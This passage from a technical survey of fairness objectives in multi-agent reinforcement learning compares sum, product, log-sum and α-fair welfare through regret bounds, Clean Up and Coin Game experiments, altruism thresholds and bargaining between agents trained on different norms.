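Imitation scored well partly because the policies that generated the data were already fairly balanced. After Adema and colleagues corrected the program, most values of β gave worse results than plain imitation. With the best β, FairDICE did about as well as imitation on most datasets and clearly better on one, which was recorded from an expert policy for a running robot. The researchers found no reliable rule for choosing β in advance. Testing different values in the real environment would defeat much of the purpose of learning from a fixed dataset.

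Adema and colleagues also tested how far the method can correct for unfair data. When 80% of the goal visits in the four-room dataset were to the same goal, FairDICE's fairness index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. In a new environment with 100 objectives, it learned a reasonably even policy from random behaviour but not from behaviour that favoured one group. The corrected method therefore works in small environments and can handle many objectives, but it needs data that include enough fair behaviour.

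### How much data does each objective need?

Researchers often measure the cost of learning by regret. If W is the objective, π* is the best policy and π_t is the policy that the learner uses in episode t, the regret after T episodes is

Regret(T) = [W(π*) − W(π_1)] + ... + [W(π*) − W(π_T)]

If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner isn't approaching the best policy. If it grows in proportion to √T, the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

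Mandal and Gan, and Ju and colleagues, both study a central controller that must learn how its environment works. Their algorithms estimate the environment from past episodes, along with a margin of error, then plan for the most favourable environment within that margin. This optimism leads the controller to try actions it has little data on. If an action turns out worse than expected, its estimated value falls and the controller tries something else.

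For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the main terms in their upper bounds on regret, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are:

| Objective | Bound on regret | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Product | n × H^(n+1) × S × √(AT) | Mandal and Gan |
| Log-sum, with every return at least ε | (1/ε) × n × H² × S × √(AT) | Ju and colleagues |
| Minimum | H² × S × √(AT) | Mandal and Gan |

The regret bound for the product grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Mandal and Gan prove that this is unavoidable. For any learner, some environment causes regret of at least the order of n × (H/2)^n × √(SAT). The bound for the log-sum has no such exponential factor, although the two objectives have the same best policy.

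The difference comes mostly from the scale of the scores. In the environment that Mandal and Gan use for their proof, every agent receives the same reward, so the same policy maximises both the sum and the product. With ten agents and ten steps per episode, a mistake that lowers every agent's return from 5.1 to 5 reduces the sum by 1, the log-sum by about 0.2 and the geometric mean by 0.1, but it reduces the product by about 2.1 million. The mistake is no harder to avoid under the product, but the loss is a larger number because the returns are multiplied.

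Dividing the product by H^n, its largest possible value, also removes the exponential from the upper bound, leaving n × H × S × √(AT). The guarantee still isn't useful in every case. If ten agents can each get at most a tenth of H, the best product is at most a ten-billionth of H^n, so even a policy with a product of zero would fall short by no more than that.

Ju and colleagues' bound depends instead on the floor ε, with a multiplier of 1/ε^α for α-fairness. With a floor of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 for the sum (α = 0), 100 for the log-sum (α = 1) and 10,000 for α = 2. The average shortfall shrinks only as 1/√T over T episodes, so if the floor is halved, the log-sum needs about four times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

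If each agent chooses its own action, Mandal and Gan's bound also grows with the square root of the number of joint actions. For ten agents with four actions each, this factor is 1,024. It comes from the number of joint actions the controller has to try, so it isn't specific to the product.

### When one agent has almost nothing

The geometric mean avoids the product's enormous numbers, but it can make learning look much slower. In multi-armed bandits, earlier work had shown that regret on the product grows with √T. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) prove in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* that the best possible rate for the geometric mean of n agents is T^((n−1)/n). This is √T for two agents and T^0.9 for ten.

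At these rates, halving the average shortfall in the product takes four times as many rounds, regardless of the number of agents. Halving the average shortfall in the geometric mean takes 2^n times as many rounds with n agents, or 1,024 times as many with ten.

The proof uses an example in which nine of ten agents, say, get 1 from every arm. The last agent gets nothing from any arm except one, which pays it very little on average. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the hidden arm pays 0.001. If each payoff is either 0 or 1, a learner that spreads its choices evenly over the arms can expect to see one success in all 10,000 rounds. It therefore has little chance of identifying the right arm in time. The table compares always picking the hidden arm with choosing evenly:

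| Objective | Hidden arm | Even choice | Shortfall per round | Regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.001 | 9.0001 | 0.0009 | 9 |
| Product | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 9 |
| Geometric mean | 0.501 | 0.398 | 0.103 | about 1,030 |
| Log-sum | −6.91 | −9.21 | 2.30 | about 23,000 |

All four objectives have the same best arm, and each row describes the same behaviour. The regret differs because the geometric mean and the logarithm are very steep near zero, so a tiny loss to an agent with almost nothing adds a lot of regret. Ju and colleagues' floor excludes this example because the last agent gets nothing from nine of the arms.

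A designer comparing learning speeds should therefore ask which shortfall matters. The product's regret of 9 reasonably describes what the learner got wrong if the last agent's 0.001 is negligible, but it is misleadingly low if the designer chose the product to protect agents with very little.

Zhang and colleagues reach the best rate with an algorithm that also plans optimistically but uses narrower margins of error for utilities close to zero. With the usual margins, their analysis would give a rate of only T^((2n−1)/(2n)) for n agents, or T^0.95 for ten.

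Learning can become impossible if payoffs change arbitrarily between rounds and the learner sees only the payoffs of the arm it picks. Suppose one agent always gets 1, while the other gets 1 from the first arm in 40% of rounds and from the second arm in 50%. If both arms pay in 30% of rounds, the average geometric mean is highest when the learner picks the first arm with probability 0.2. If both pay in only 20% of rounds, the best probability is about 0.31. The learner never sees both arms' payoffs in the same round, so it can't tell these cases apart, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for the product. Maximising the sum avoids this problem because the sum depends only on how often each arm pays, not on how often they pay together.

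The gap between objectives largely disappears when the learner can see the reward every arm would have given. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order √(KT log T) for K arms, even if rewards change arbitrarily. The bound doesn't depend on the number of agents, and it holds for any concave welfare function that takes values between 0 and 1 and never falls when every agent does at least as well, including the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. With this feedback, the learner in the hidden-arm example would expect to see the first success after about 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000.

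## What happened when agents were trained on each objective?

Regret bounds describe the worst case, and most of the bounds above assume one central controller. Experiments can test agents that each have their own neural network and learn by trial and error. In one comparison, agents trained on the log-sum collected about three times as many apples as agents trained on the sum, even though the sum directly rewards the total number of apples. This gap is better evidence about how well each group learned than about which objective a designer should want.

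### Seven agents in Clean Up

In their paper on altruism, Xu and colleagues put seven agents in Clean Up, the game in which apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Each agent starts at a random place and sees only an 11-by-11 window around itself. Xu and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps so that an agent starting near the apples would have an advantage over one starting near the river.

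Each agent has one network for its policy and another for estimating its return. The agents share no parameters, so they can learn different roles. They learn with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and all seven pursue the same objective. This objective is the sum of the seven returns in one group and the log-sum in the other, for which the algorithm uses the fair advantage. Training lasted 300,000 steps, or 3,000 episodes if that total covers all ten copies of the game that ran in parallel.

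Xu and colleagues measured the total number of apples per episode and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If agent i eats c_i apples, the coefficient is

G = (sum over all i and j of |c_i − c_j|) / (2n × (c_1 + ... + c_n))

For returns of (10, 1), the differences sum to 9 + 9 = 18 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 11 = 44, so G is about 0.41. An equal split gives zero. If one agent takes everything, G is (n − 1)/n, or 0.86 for seven agents. Doubling every agent's apples leaves G unchanged, so interpreting it also requires the total.

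| Trained on | Apples per episode | Gini coefficient | Who collected apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum | about 120 | about 0.2 or less | all seven, in similar amounts |
| Sum | about 40 | near 0.8 | two agents |

The other five agents in the sum-trained group cleaned the river or did nothing. If the two collectors had shared the apples equally, G would have been 0.71. G is 0.8 when one of them takes four fifths of the harvest, or 32 apples to the other's 8.

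### Why the sum shouldn't lose on total apples

Xu and colleagues conclude that the log-sum led to fairer and more efficient behaviour. The efficiency claim needs care because, by definition, no joint policy has a larger total return than the one that maximises the sum. Both groups used the same kind of networks, so the policies the log-sum group found were also available to the sum group. The sum-trained agents therefore reached at most about a third of the best possible harvest.

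Discounting can't explain the gap. The agents maximise discounted returns, but the harvest is an undiscounted count, so in principle a few early apples could be worth more than many late ones. If γ is 0.99, though, 120 apples that all arrive on the last of the 100 steps are still worth 120 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 44, while 40 apples are worth at most 40, even if they all arrive on the first step.

The running game shows how an experiment can produce this kind of result. Suppose agent 1 plays D with probability p and agent 2 independently plays D with probability q. Their total expected return is

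V_1 + V_2 = 8 + 3p + 3q − 10pq

If p and q both start at 0.5, the total is 8.5. Agents that learn to maximise the product of expected returns end up at p = q = 0.3, where the total is 8.9. If the sum-trained agents had barely moved from 0.5, an experimenter would see a higher total from training on the product. But the highest possible total is 11, which occurs when exactly one agent defects.

The sum is also harder to maximise in this game. The slope of the total with respect to p is 3 − 10q, and with respect to q it is 3 − 10p. Two agents that start at 0.5 and follow these slopes both defect less until they reach 0.3, where both slopes are zero and the total is only 8.9. To do better, one agent has to defect more while the other defects less. Random noise will eventually move them away from this point, because any small difference between them grows. Maximising the product doesn't require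 the agents to take different roles, since its peak is at p = q = 0.3.

The Gini coefficient near 0.8 also comes from a group that had learned badly, so we can't infer from it how unequal the best policy for the sum would be. That policy could well be unequal, because the sum doesn't depend on who eats the apples, and an agent that always cleans wastes no time walking between the river and the trees.

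With this algorithm and this much training time, a designer who cared only about the total harvest would still have done better to train on the log-sum.

### Why was the log-sum easier to learn?

Xu and colleagues blame the shared reward. Under the sum, each agent's training signal includes apples that other agents would have collected anyway, so the agent struggles to tell which of its own actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose an action affects only the agent that takes it, and the estimates of the seven agents' advantages contain equal and independent noise. Adding the estimates makes the variance of the noise seven times as large, so an agent needs about seven times as much data to judge its action equally well. But the agent can't ignore the others' rewards, because they are the main sign that cleaning the river was worthwhile.

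Xu and colleagues add that dividing by expected returns greatly reduces the weight of other agents' rewards, but this is true only for agents that earn more than the one that is learning. If every agent has a return of 10, every advantage has a weight of 0.1, and the other agents contribute the same share of the noise as before. But if a collector has a return of 16 and an idle agent has a return of 1, the idle agent's own advantage counts 16 times as much as the collector's. The log-sum gives an agent that has fallen behind a much clearer signal to start collecting, which fits the even harvest. Agents collected still more apples in further runs where they gave less weight to one another's returns, which also fits the explanation.

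Another possible cause is that the two groups explored by different amounts. The training included an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their actions varied. Dividing the advantages by the returns changes their size relative to this bonus, unless the program rescales them afterwards.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, in which apples grew back fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. They suggest adding agents and slowing the growth to see what happens when apples are scarce, and testing the sum with stronger algorithms. They also acknowledge that they haven't proved that training converges, or that updates still improve the objective when PPO uses the new advantage. The shaded bands in their charts show the highest and lowest values in a moving window of 50 runs, so you can't tell from them how much the result would change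 if training were repeated from the start with a new random seed.

### A smaller gap against stronger baselines

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues published a follow-up that addressed the missing theory and the weak competition. In their α-fair method, the agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made. The proof rests on an inequality:

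new objective − old objective ≥ sum over agents of (predicted gain − C × size of policy change)

An agent can always keep its old policy, which contributes zero to the right-hand side, so an agent that chooses the update with the largest contribution never contributes less than zero. The objective therefore never falls. Xu and colleagues also prove that the objective converges, and that training can settle only at joint policies where no agent could raise the group's objective by changing its policy alone.

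Such a policy need not be the best one. In Stastny and colleagues' game, both agents get zero if their choices differ. Their returns total 5 if both choose B and 4 if both choose S. An agent that switches alone from S lowers the total to zero, so training can stay at S without contradicting the theorem.

The constant C is also very large. For seven agents, with γ = 0.99, α = 1, ν = 0.1 and advantages of at most 1, it is about 31 million, compared with about 280,000 for the sum. A penalty this large would leave the agents' policies almost unchanged, so the two algorithms in the experiments, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, cap the size of each update instead. The theorem also assumes that agents see the full state and know their advantages exactly, so it motivates these algorithms but does not guarantee how they behave.

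Xu and colleagues tested them with α set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The baselines were the original HATRPO and HAPPO, trained on the sum, and the log-sum version of MAPPO from the earlier paper. The agents played Clean Up, now with 500-step episodes, and Common Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby. An agent gains by picking the last apples in a patch, but then nothing grows there again. In both games, agents can also zap one another, which sends the target to a random place.

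| | Common Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Total apples, α-fair methods against the sum | slightly higher | almost the same |
| Gini coefficient as α rises | falls, except for HAPPO at α = 1.5 | generally falls |
| Log-sum MAPPO | level with α-fair HATRPO; more apples than α-fair HAPPO, but less equal | better than the new methods |

The threefold gap in Clean Up had nearly disappeared. The episodes were five times as long and the algorithms were different, so we can't attribute the change entirely to better training. But it is what we would expect if the original sum-trained agents had learned badly. Returns were still more equal among the α-fair agents than among the improved sum-trained agents, so the evidence that α-fair training makes returns more equal is stronger than the evidence that it produces more apples.

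The agents' other behaviour differed less. In Clean Up, every group settled at about 200 cleaning actions and 50 to 100 zaps per episode. In Common Harvest, all groups learned to keep some apples growing until the end. They also nearly stopped zapping, except for agents trained with HAPPO on the sum or with α = 0.5. Agents trained on the sum with HATRPO stopped zapping, so the objective alone doesn't explain the difference.

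Training became unstable when α was above 1. With ν = 0.1, an agent with a return of zero has about 14 times the weight of an agent with a return of 20 at α = 0.5, 201 times at α = 1, and about 2,850 times at α = 1.5. The agents that have learned least then determine almost the whole update, and if they fail to explore, the update becomes erratic. In Clean Up, α-fair HAPPO's harvest dropped sharply several times during training at α = 1.5. Smaller updates helped somewhat, and Xu and colleagues cut the cap on α-fair HATRPO's update size to a tenth of its usual value in that setting.

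In Clean Up, the older log-sum method, which has no theoretical guarantee, did better than the methods that have one. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that updates don't make the objective worse under ideal conditions, not that learning will be fast or the final policy good.

### Experiments with other fair objectives

In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues train agents to maximise a welfare function of the returns of the people a system serves, such as drivers at a set of traffic lights. Their method works with the log-sum, other α-fair objectives and generalised Gini functions. They argue that choosing such a function and training on it directly isn't enough, because agents have to learn both how to earn reward and how to share it.

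Zimmer and colleagues give each agent two policies. A self-oriented policy learns to maximise the returns of the people the agent serves. It passes its suggested action probabilities to a team-oriented policy, which learns to maximise everyone's welfare. They report that this design outperformed earlier approaches in efficiency and equity. A group's results can therefore improve without a change in its objective.

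Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, maximised a generalised Gini function, not the product. The two are similar in form. With two agents, a weight of 3/4 on the lower return and 1/4 on the higher one gives

3/4 × lower return + 1/4 × higher return = ordinary mean × (1 − G)

just as the geometric mean is the ordinary mean times exp(−L). In the running game, this function is 3.25 at (D, C) and 4 at (C, C), so it also prefers mutual cooperation.

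The experiments used two games. In one, three agents move on a small grid with random transitions. In the other, ten agents chase three ghosts, and an agent grows bigger and faster with each ghost it eats, so early luck leads to further success. Siddique and colleagues' new method extends IPPO, in which each agent runs PPO independently. They also tested a version in which agents communicate. In both games, the new methods had the highest totals, the least variation between agents and the highest minimum return. Zimmer and colleagues' method did worse on the grid, perhaps because it relies on information about neighbouring agents.

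IPPO is the most informative comparison here because the new method is built on it. If the IPPO agents were maximising the total, their lower total again means they had more to learn. It is also unclear how much the welfare function contributed. Siddique and colleagues say they approximate each agent's own reward with the team's reward. Returns estimated from the same reward would be nearly equal, so the function would have little inequality to correct.

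### Negotiators that pursue neither objective

In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, each agent tries to maximise its own final payoff rather than the sum or product of all agents' payoffs. The paper reports no results for a central planner that maximises either one, so it doesn't show how close the negotiating agents come to the best outcome under either objective.

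In these games, pairs of players take turns making binding commitments. The commitments count towards goals that some players want and others oppose, and everyone receives a payoff only at the end. The largest games come from a role-play exercise about climate negotiations and have 22 players and 45 goals. The benchmark compares several ways of judging a partial agreement, using the total payoff gained relative to a baseline in which each player acts alone:

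| How players judge a deal in the climate games | Total gain over no negotiation |
|---|---|
| Assume that others will carry out credible threats | 27 |
| Count only the immediate payoff | 19 |
| Assume that every goal they like will be met anyway | −83 |
| Ask GPT-5-mini, without training | −2,237 |

In other games from the benchmark, agents trained with PPO also did worse than no negotiation. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

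These scores are sums, so a gain of 27 could mean that most players gained a little or that one gained a lot at the others' expense. The paper suggests also reporting the smallest gain, the variance of the gains or the share of players who benefit.

One of its examples shows how negotiation can produce poor results for reasons other than the choice of objective. Two players can complete a goal worth 30 to each of them. The proposer bundles it with a second goal, which is worth 10 to the proposer and −25 to the partner. A partner who looks only at the immediate payoff accepts the bundle, since 30 − 25 = 5 is better than nothing. The proposer then gets 40 and the partner gets 5, for a sum of 45 and a product of 200. If the partner had refused and waited for the first goal alone, each would have got 30, for a sum of 60 and a product of 900. Both objectives favour refusing, but the partner accepts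 because it doesn't look ahead.

Calculating the planner's best outcome under each objective would be a useful next step, but the product objective may have no solution in some games. It requires a positive payoff for every player, which may be impossible when most goals do more harm than good. The sum has no such requirement, and the planner can always get a sum of zero by having nobody commit to anything.

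### What would a clean test hold fixed?

A comparison isolates the objective only if nothing else differs. The settings that Xu and colleagues list for their follow-up show which of their comparisons come close:

| Comparison | What differs besides the objective |
|---|---|
| HATRPO in Common Harvest, sum against any α | no listed training setting |
| HATRPO in Clean Up, sum against α = 0.5 or 1 | no listed training setting |
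| HATRPO in Clean Up, sum against α = 1.5 | cap on updates ten times smaller, more solver steps |
| HAPPO in Common Harvest, sum against α = 1 or 1.5 | higher learning rate for the policy |
| HAPPO in Clean Up, sum against α = 0.5 | looser limit on updates |

Log-sum MAPPO and α-fair HATRPO at α = 1 have nearly the same objective but use different algorithms. The algorithm made a noticeable difference in Clean Up, where the α-fair and sum-trained methods collected almost the same number of apples.

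Identical settings aren't necessarily fair, because a learning rate that suits the sum may be too high for the log-sum. A better test would give each objective the same amount of tuning, then train each group from many random seeds. The α-fair methods also estimate each agent's return with a separate network, while the sum-trained baselines learn from one global reward. The test could use separate estimates for both and change only the weights on the advantages.

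The test should also report both objectives for both groups. If the sum-trained group has the lower total, it needs more training before anyone can draw conclusions about the sum. The first Clean Up experiment fails this check, but FairDICE's four-room experiment passes it because each policy scored higher than the other on the objective it was trained on.

When a group fails, the experimenter can continue training the log-sum policies on the sum. In Clean Up, the sum-trained agents would then start at about 120 apples instead of near zero. If the total rose while some agents' harvests shrank, the experimenter could measure how much equality is lost for each extra apple. If nothing changed, the same behaviour might be best under both objectives, or the agents might be stuck where no single agent can improve the total alone.

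## What changes when each agent chooses for itself?

A joint policy can maximise welfare without being an equilibrium. In the running game, (C, C) has the largest product, but either player can raise its own return from 4 to 10 by switching to D. (D, C) and (C, D) tie for the largest sum, but in each, the player choosing C can raise its return from 1 to 2 by switching to D. A central controller can enforce any of these outcomes, but two selfish learners will end up at (D, D).

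Economists measure the resulting loss with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) explains that the second ratio measures the loss that remains even if a benevolent coordinator picks the equilibrium. The running game has only one equilibrium, so the two ratios are equal. They are 11/4 = 2.75 for the sum and 4/2 = 2 for the geometric mean of the four outcomes.

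Self-interest reduces welfare much less in some settings. The price of anarchy for the sum is at most about 1.58 in that paper's auctions. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) studies markets in which each buyer spends a fixed budget and gains less and less from each extra unit. At equilibrium, the budget-weighted geometric mean is always at least 69% of its largest possible value. Social dilemmas have no such limit. Both ratios would grow without bound if the running game's payoffs of 2 and 1 shrank towards zero, with the first remaining larger than the second.

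### How much altruism makes cooperation stable?

One remedy is to change what the agents want. Suppose each agent adds λ times the other's payoff to its own, so that λ = 0 is pure selfishness and λ = 1 gives both payoffs equal weight. As before, R is each player's payoff from mutual cooperation, T is the lone defector's and S is the lone cooperator's. Mutual cooperation is stable if neither player gains by defecting:

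R + λR ≥ T + λS

λ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

In their paper on altruism, Xu and colleagues apply the same test to the logarithms of the payoffs:

log R + λ log R ≥ log T + λ log S

λ ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

If T is no larger than R, defecting doesn't pay and the threshold is zero.

In the running game, the plain threshold is 6/3 = 2, so each player would have to care twice as much about the other's payoff as about its own. The log threshold is 0.916/1.386, or about 0.66. When λ is above the log threshold, C is the better choice whatever the other player does, so (C, C) is the only equilibrium. With plain payoffs and λ = 1, both players want the largest sum, so the only equilibria without randomisation are the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other.

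The log threshold is lower than the plain one whenever T > R > S > 0. The proof again uses the fact that log y is less than y − 1 unless y = 1. Setting y = T/R and then y = S/R gives

log T − log R < (T − R) / R

log R − log S > (R − S) / R

The plain threshold can be written as (T − R)/R divided by (R − S)/R. The log threshold has a smaller numerator and a larger denominator, so it is lower.

If λ can't exceed 1, plain altruism can stabilise mutual cooperation only when 2R ≥ T + S, and log altruism only when R² ≥ T × S. The first condition means that mutual cooperation has at least as large a sum of returns as exploitation, and the second means the same for the product. Plain altruism with λ below 1 can therefore stabilise mutual cooperation in every game that meets Xu and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. The running game doesn't meet that definition, so only log altruism works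 there.

### What the lower threshold depends on

The thresholds of 0.66 in the log version and 2 in the plain version require the same sacrifice. A player that stays at (C, C) gives up a gain of 6 to spare the other a loss of 3, so it must value each unit of the other's return at least twice as highly as a unit of its own. On the log scale, the player's gain from 4 to 10 is worth 0.153 per unit, and the other's loss from 4 to 1 is worth 0.462 per unit, about three times as much. Multiplying that ratio by 0.66 gives 2. The log version needs a smaller λ because the logarithm already gives the other player's loss more weight per unit.

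How much it supplies depends on where zero lies. The table shows what happens when we add a constant to every payoff in the running game:

| Constant added | Plain threshold | Log threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 2 | 0.19 |
| −0.9 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.92 |

The log threshold falls to zero as the exploited player's payoff approaches zero, because the logarithm then treats exploitation as an almost unlimited loss. In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3 and S = 0. The plain threshold is 2/3 and the log threshold is undefined, but if S were 0.001, the log threshold would be about 0.06. Such a low threshold reflects the reward scale more than how easily agents cooperate.

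*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses a related measure that doesn't have this problem. Each player keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The "self-interest level" is the largest s that still resolves the dilemma, and it doesn't change when all the rewards are shifted or rescaled. With two players, λ = (1 − s)/s, so a plain threshold of 2 means each player keeps only a third of its own reward. The paper requires s to be at least an equal share, which is a half for two players, so no exchange of this kind stabilises (C, C) in the running game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to stochastic games. In one of its examples, agents start to contribute partially at one value of s and fully only at a lower one.

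Xu and colleagues' theorem also compares only fixed choices. Their objective for stochastic games takes the logarithm of expected returns, and there a player may gain by defecting occasionally. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects with probability p, the expected returns are 4 + 6p and 4 − 3p. At p = 0, player 1's objective rises at the rate

6/4 − λ × 3/4

so occasional defection pays unless λ is at least 2. The plain threshold has returned, and this happens with any payoffs, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over small changes. At λ = 1, player 1 does best by defecting a third of the time, which gives returns of (6, 3) and a product of 18. The lower threshold applies if players can't randomise, or if they take the logarithm of each episode's payoffs before averaging.

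Finally, the theorem takes the agents' altruism as given. A designer who trains the whole group can set λ for everyone. But if each boat has its own owner, an owner who cares only about money does better by setting λ to zero, since a selfish boat earns 10 beside an altruistic one.

### Partly altruistic agents in Clean Up

Xu and colleagues also varied λ among the seven agents in Clean Up. Each agent maximised the logarithm of its own expected return plus λ times the sum of the other agents' logarithms, so λ = 1 gives the ordinary log-sum. With MAPPO, all the groups learned to collect more apples and ended with fairly equal harvests. The group with λ = 0.7 collected the most. The harvest was smaller at λ = 0.2, where the agents were nearly selfish and less inclined to coordinate on cleaning the river. The fully altruistic group (λ = 1) did worst on total harvest and equality.

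As with the sum-trained agents, this ranking is probably due to learning. The group with λ = 0.7 had a larger and more even harvest, so its behaviour probably scored higher on the log-sum too.

A middle value of λ might help because it reduces the noise discussed earlier. If all seven agents have equal returns, reducing λ from 1 to 0.7 lowers the variance of the noise in each agent's training signal from 7 units to about 3.9. Relative to the noise, the signal from an action that helps only the agent itself, such as picking an apple, becomes 33% stronger, while the signal from an action that helps only the others, such as cleaning, becomes only 7% weaker. At λ = 0.2, the signal for cleaning is less than half as strong as at λ = 1.

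Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with MAA2C, a simpler algorithm without PPO's limit on updates. A value of 0.5 gave both the best harvest and the best equality, but harvests dropped steeply several times during training, and the researchers call the results difficult to interpret. Both experiments mostly show how well agents learned to cooperate. The theorem's threshold determines whether agents who already cooperate would stop, so neither experiment tests the theorem.

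### Reciprocity instead of altruism

Selfish agents can also sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly. Suppose the running game's payoffs are daily rewards, and each boat switches to D for good if the other breaks an agreement. Cooperating earns 4 a day, while breaking the agreement earns 10 once and 2 a day afterwards. Mutual cooperation is stable if

4 ≥ 10(1 − γ) + 2γ

which requires γ to be at least 0.75. Taking turns to exploit each other is stable from γ = 0.125, because the exploited boat gives up only 1 today and gets 10 tomorrow.

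Learning algorithms can also include reciprocity. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method for agents that try to influence how others learn. Each agent adds the others' advantages to its own, with a weight that depends on its own past advantages. The weight is positive when the agent has done better than expected, which favours actions that help the others, and negative when it has done worse, which favours actions that hurt them. This weight plays the role of λ, but the agent uses it to increase its own return.

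Reciprocity can make many outcomes stable, which creates a new difficulty. Two patient boats could cooperate every day, take turns, or agree to let one exploit the other more often. The boats prefer different arrangements, and self-interest alone doesn't determine which one they should choose.

### Designers with different objectives

Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. If different companies train the players, the companies may choose different but defensible welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. In a symmetric game, the players can settle it with a shared coin toss, but an asymmetric game may have no such obvious compromise.

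Their simplest test repeats the earlier game that pays (4, 1) for B, (2, 2) for S and nothing for a mismatch. They train agents with a version of tit-for-tat. Each agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, along with a punishment policy that it uses if the other player departs from the cooperative one. One group maximised the sum. The other maximised the sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft from March 2021, give the average payoffs per round over 40 training runs:

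| Objectives of the two agents | How they trained | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the sum | together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both the sum | separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both the penalised sum | together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both the penalised sum | separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | separately | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training the agents separately did little harm when they had the same objective. When their objectives differed, one always chose B and the other always chose S, so both got nothing. Both would have been better off if they had shared either objective.

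Neither group maximised the product, which is largest when the players alternate between B and S, for average payoffs of (3, 1.5). Leaving punishment aside, if one agent alternated and its partner always chose B, their choices would match half the time, for average payoffs of (2, 0.5). Pairing an agent that maximises the sum with one that maximises the product would therefore also lower payoffs here, though by less than in the experiment.

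Agents can disagree even if nobody gives them a welfare function. The draft also tested LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its own update will change the other's learning. Agents that trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34, but agents from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much. Most runs had settled near (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), which maximise the sum, the product and the penalised sum respectively. Random differences in training had in effect determined each pair's norm. LOLA agents from different runs did cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the one obvious agreement.

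The published paper adds a harder test, an asymmetric version of the Coin Game. The players must collect some coins together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Other coins are for one player alone. The sum is largest if the players always collect the shared coins, while under the penalised sum, the player who benefits less can sometimes take a coin of its own. On a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best score on at least one of the two objectives, mismatched agents scored 0.12. With the objectives swapped between the roles, they scored 0.92. One likely reason for the difference is that neither player treats sharing as defection if the favoured player is the one willing to share. If the other player takes its own coin, a partner that maximises the sum may treat this as defection. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing behaviour that served a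 different but impartial objective.

### Accepting more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues address this by giving each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If an agent notices that its partner is following a different function, it picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in that set. In the asymmetric Coin Game, this raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which of the two players became flexible.

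The draft shows the weakness of this remedy in the game with B and S. Two agents announce which objectives they accept and choose at random from those they have in common:

| | Player 2 insists on the penalised sum | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on the sum | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents get (3, 1.5), which has the largest product although neither agent is maximising it. But when the other player is flexible, player 1 gains by insisting on the sum, and player 2 gains by insisting on the penalised sum. This makes the choice of norms a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each insists a third of the time, so they both insist and clash in one round out of nine, and their expected returns are about 2.67 and 1.33.

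The conflict between flexibility and safety is hard to avoid. Suppose player 1 follows its part of the (4, 1) equilibrium and player 2 follows its part of the (2, 2) equilibrium. Player 1 can get at most 2, because that is what a best response to player 2's strategy earns. For the same reason, player 2 can get at most 1. To do better than (2, 1) against partners with other norms, agents have to depart from equilibrium strategies, which leaves them open to exploitation. If they keep to equilibrium strategies, they can do much worse than (2, 1), as the zeros in the experiment show.

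If agents can make binding agreements, ordinary bargaining may determine how they share the returns. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents who take turns proposing how to split a pie, where each rejection multiplies what is left by δ. The first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie, which is about 53% for δ = 0.9 and approaches half as δ approaches 1. When the agents are very patient (δ close to 1), this process leads to Nash's bargaining solution even though both are selfish.

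A designer who prefers a different bargaining rule may still object to that result. Suppose one agent values a share x at x and the other, who is risk-averse, values it at √x. Nash's solution gives the first agent two thirds of the total, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it about 62%. Garrido-Merchán calls this "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", so better algorithms won't resolve the disagreement.

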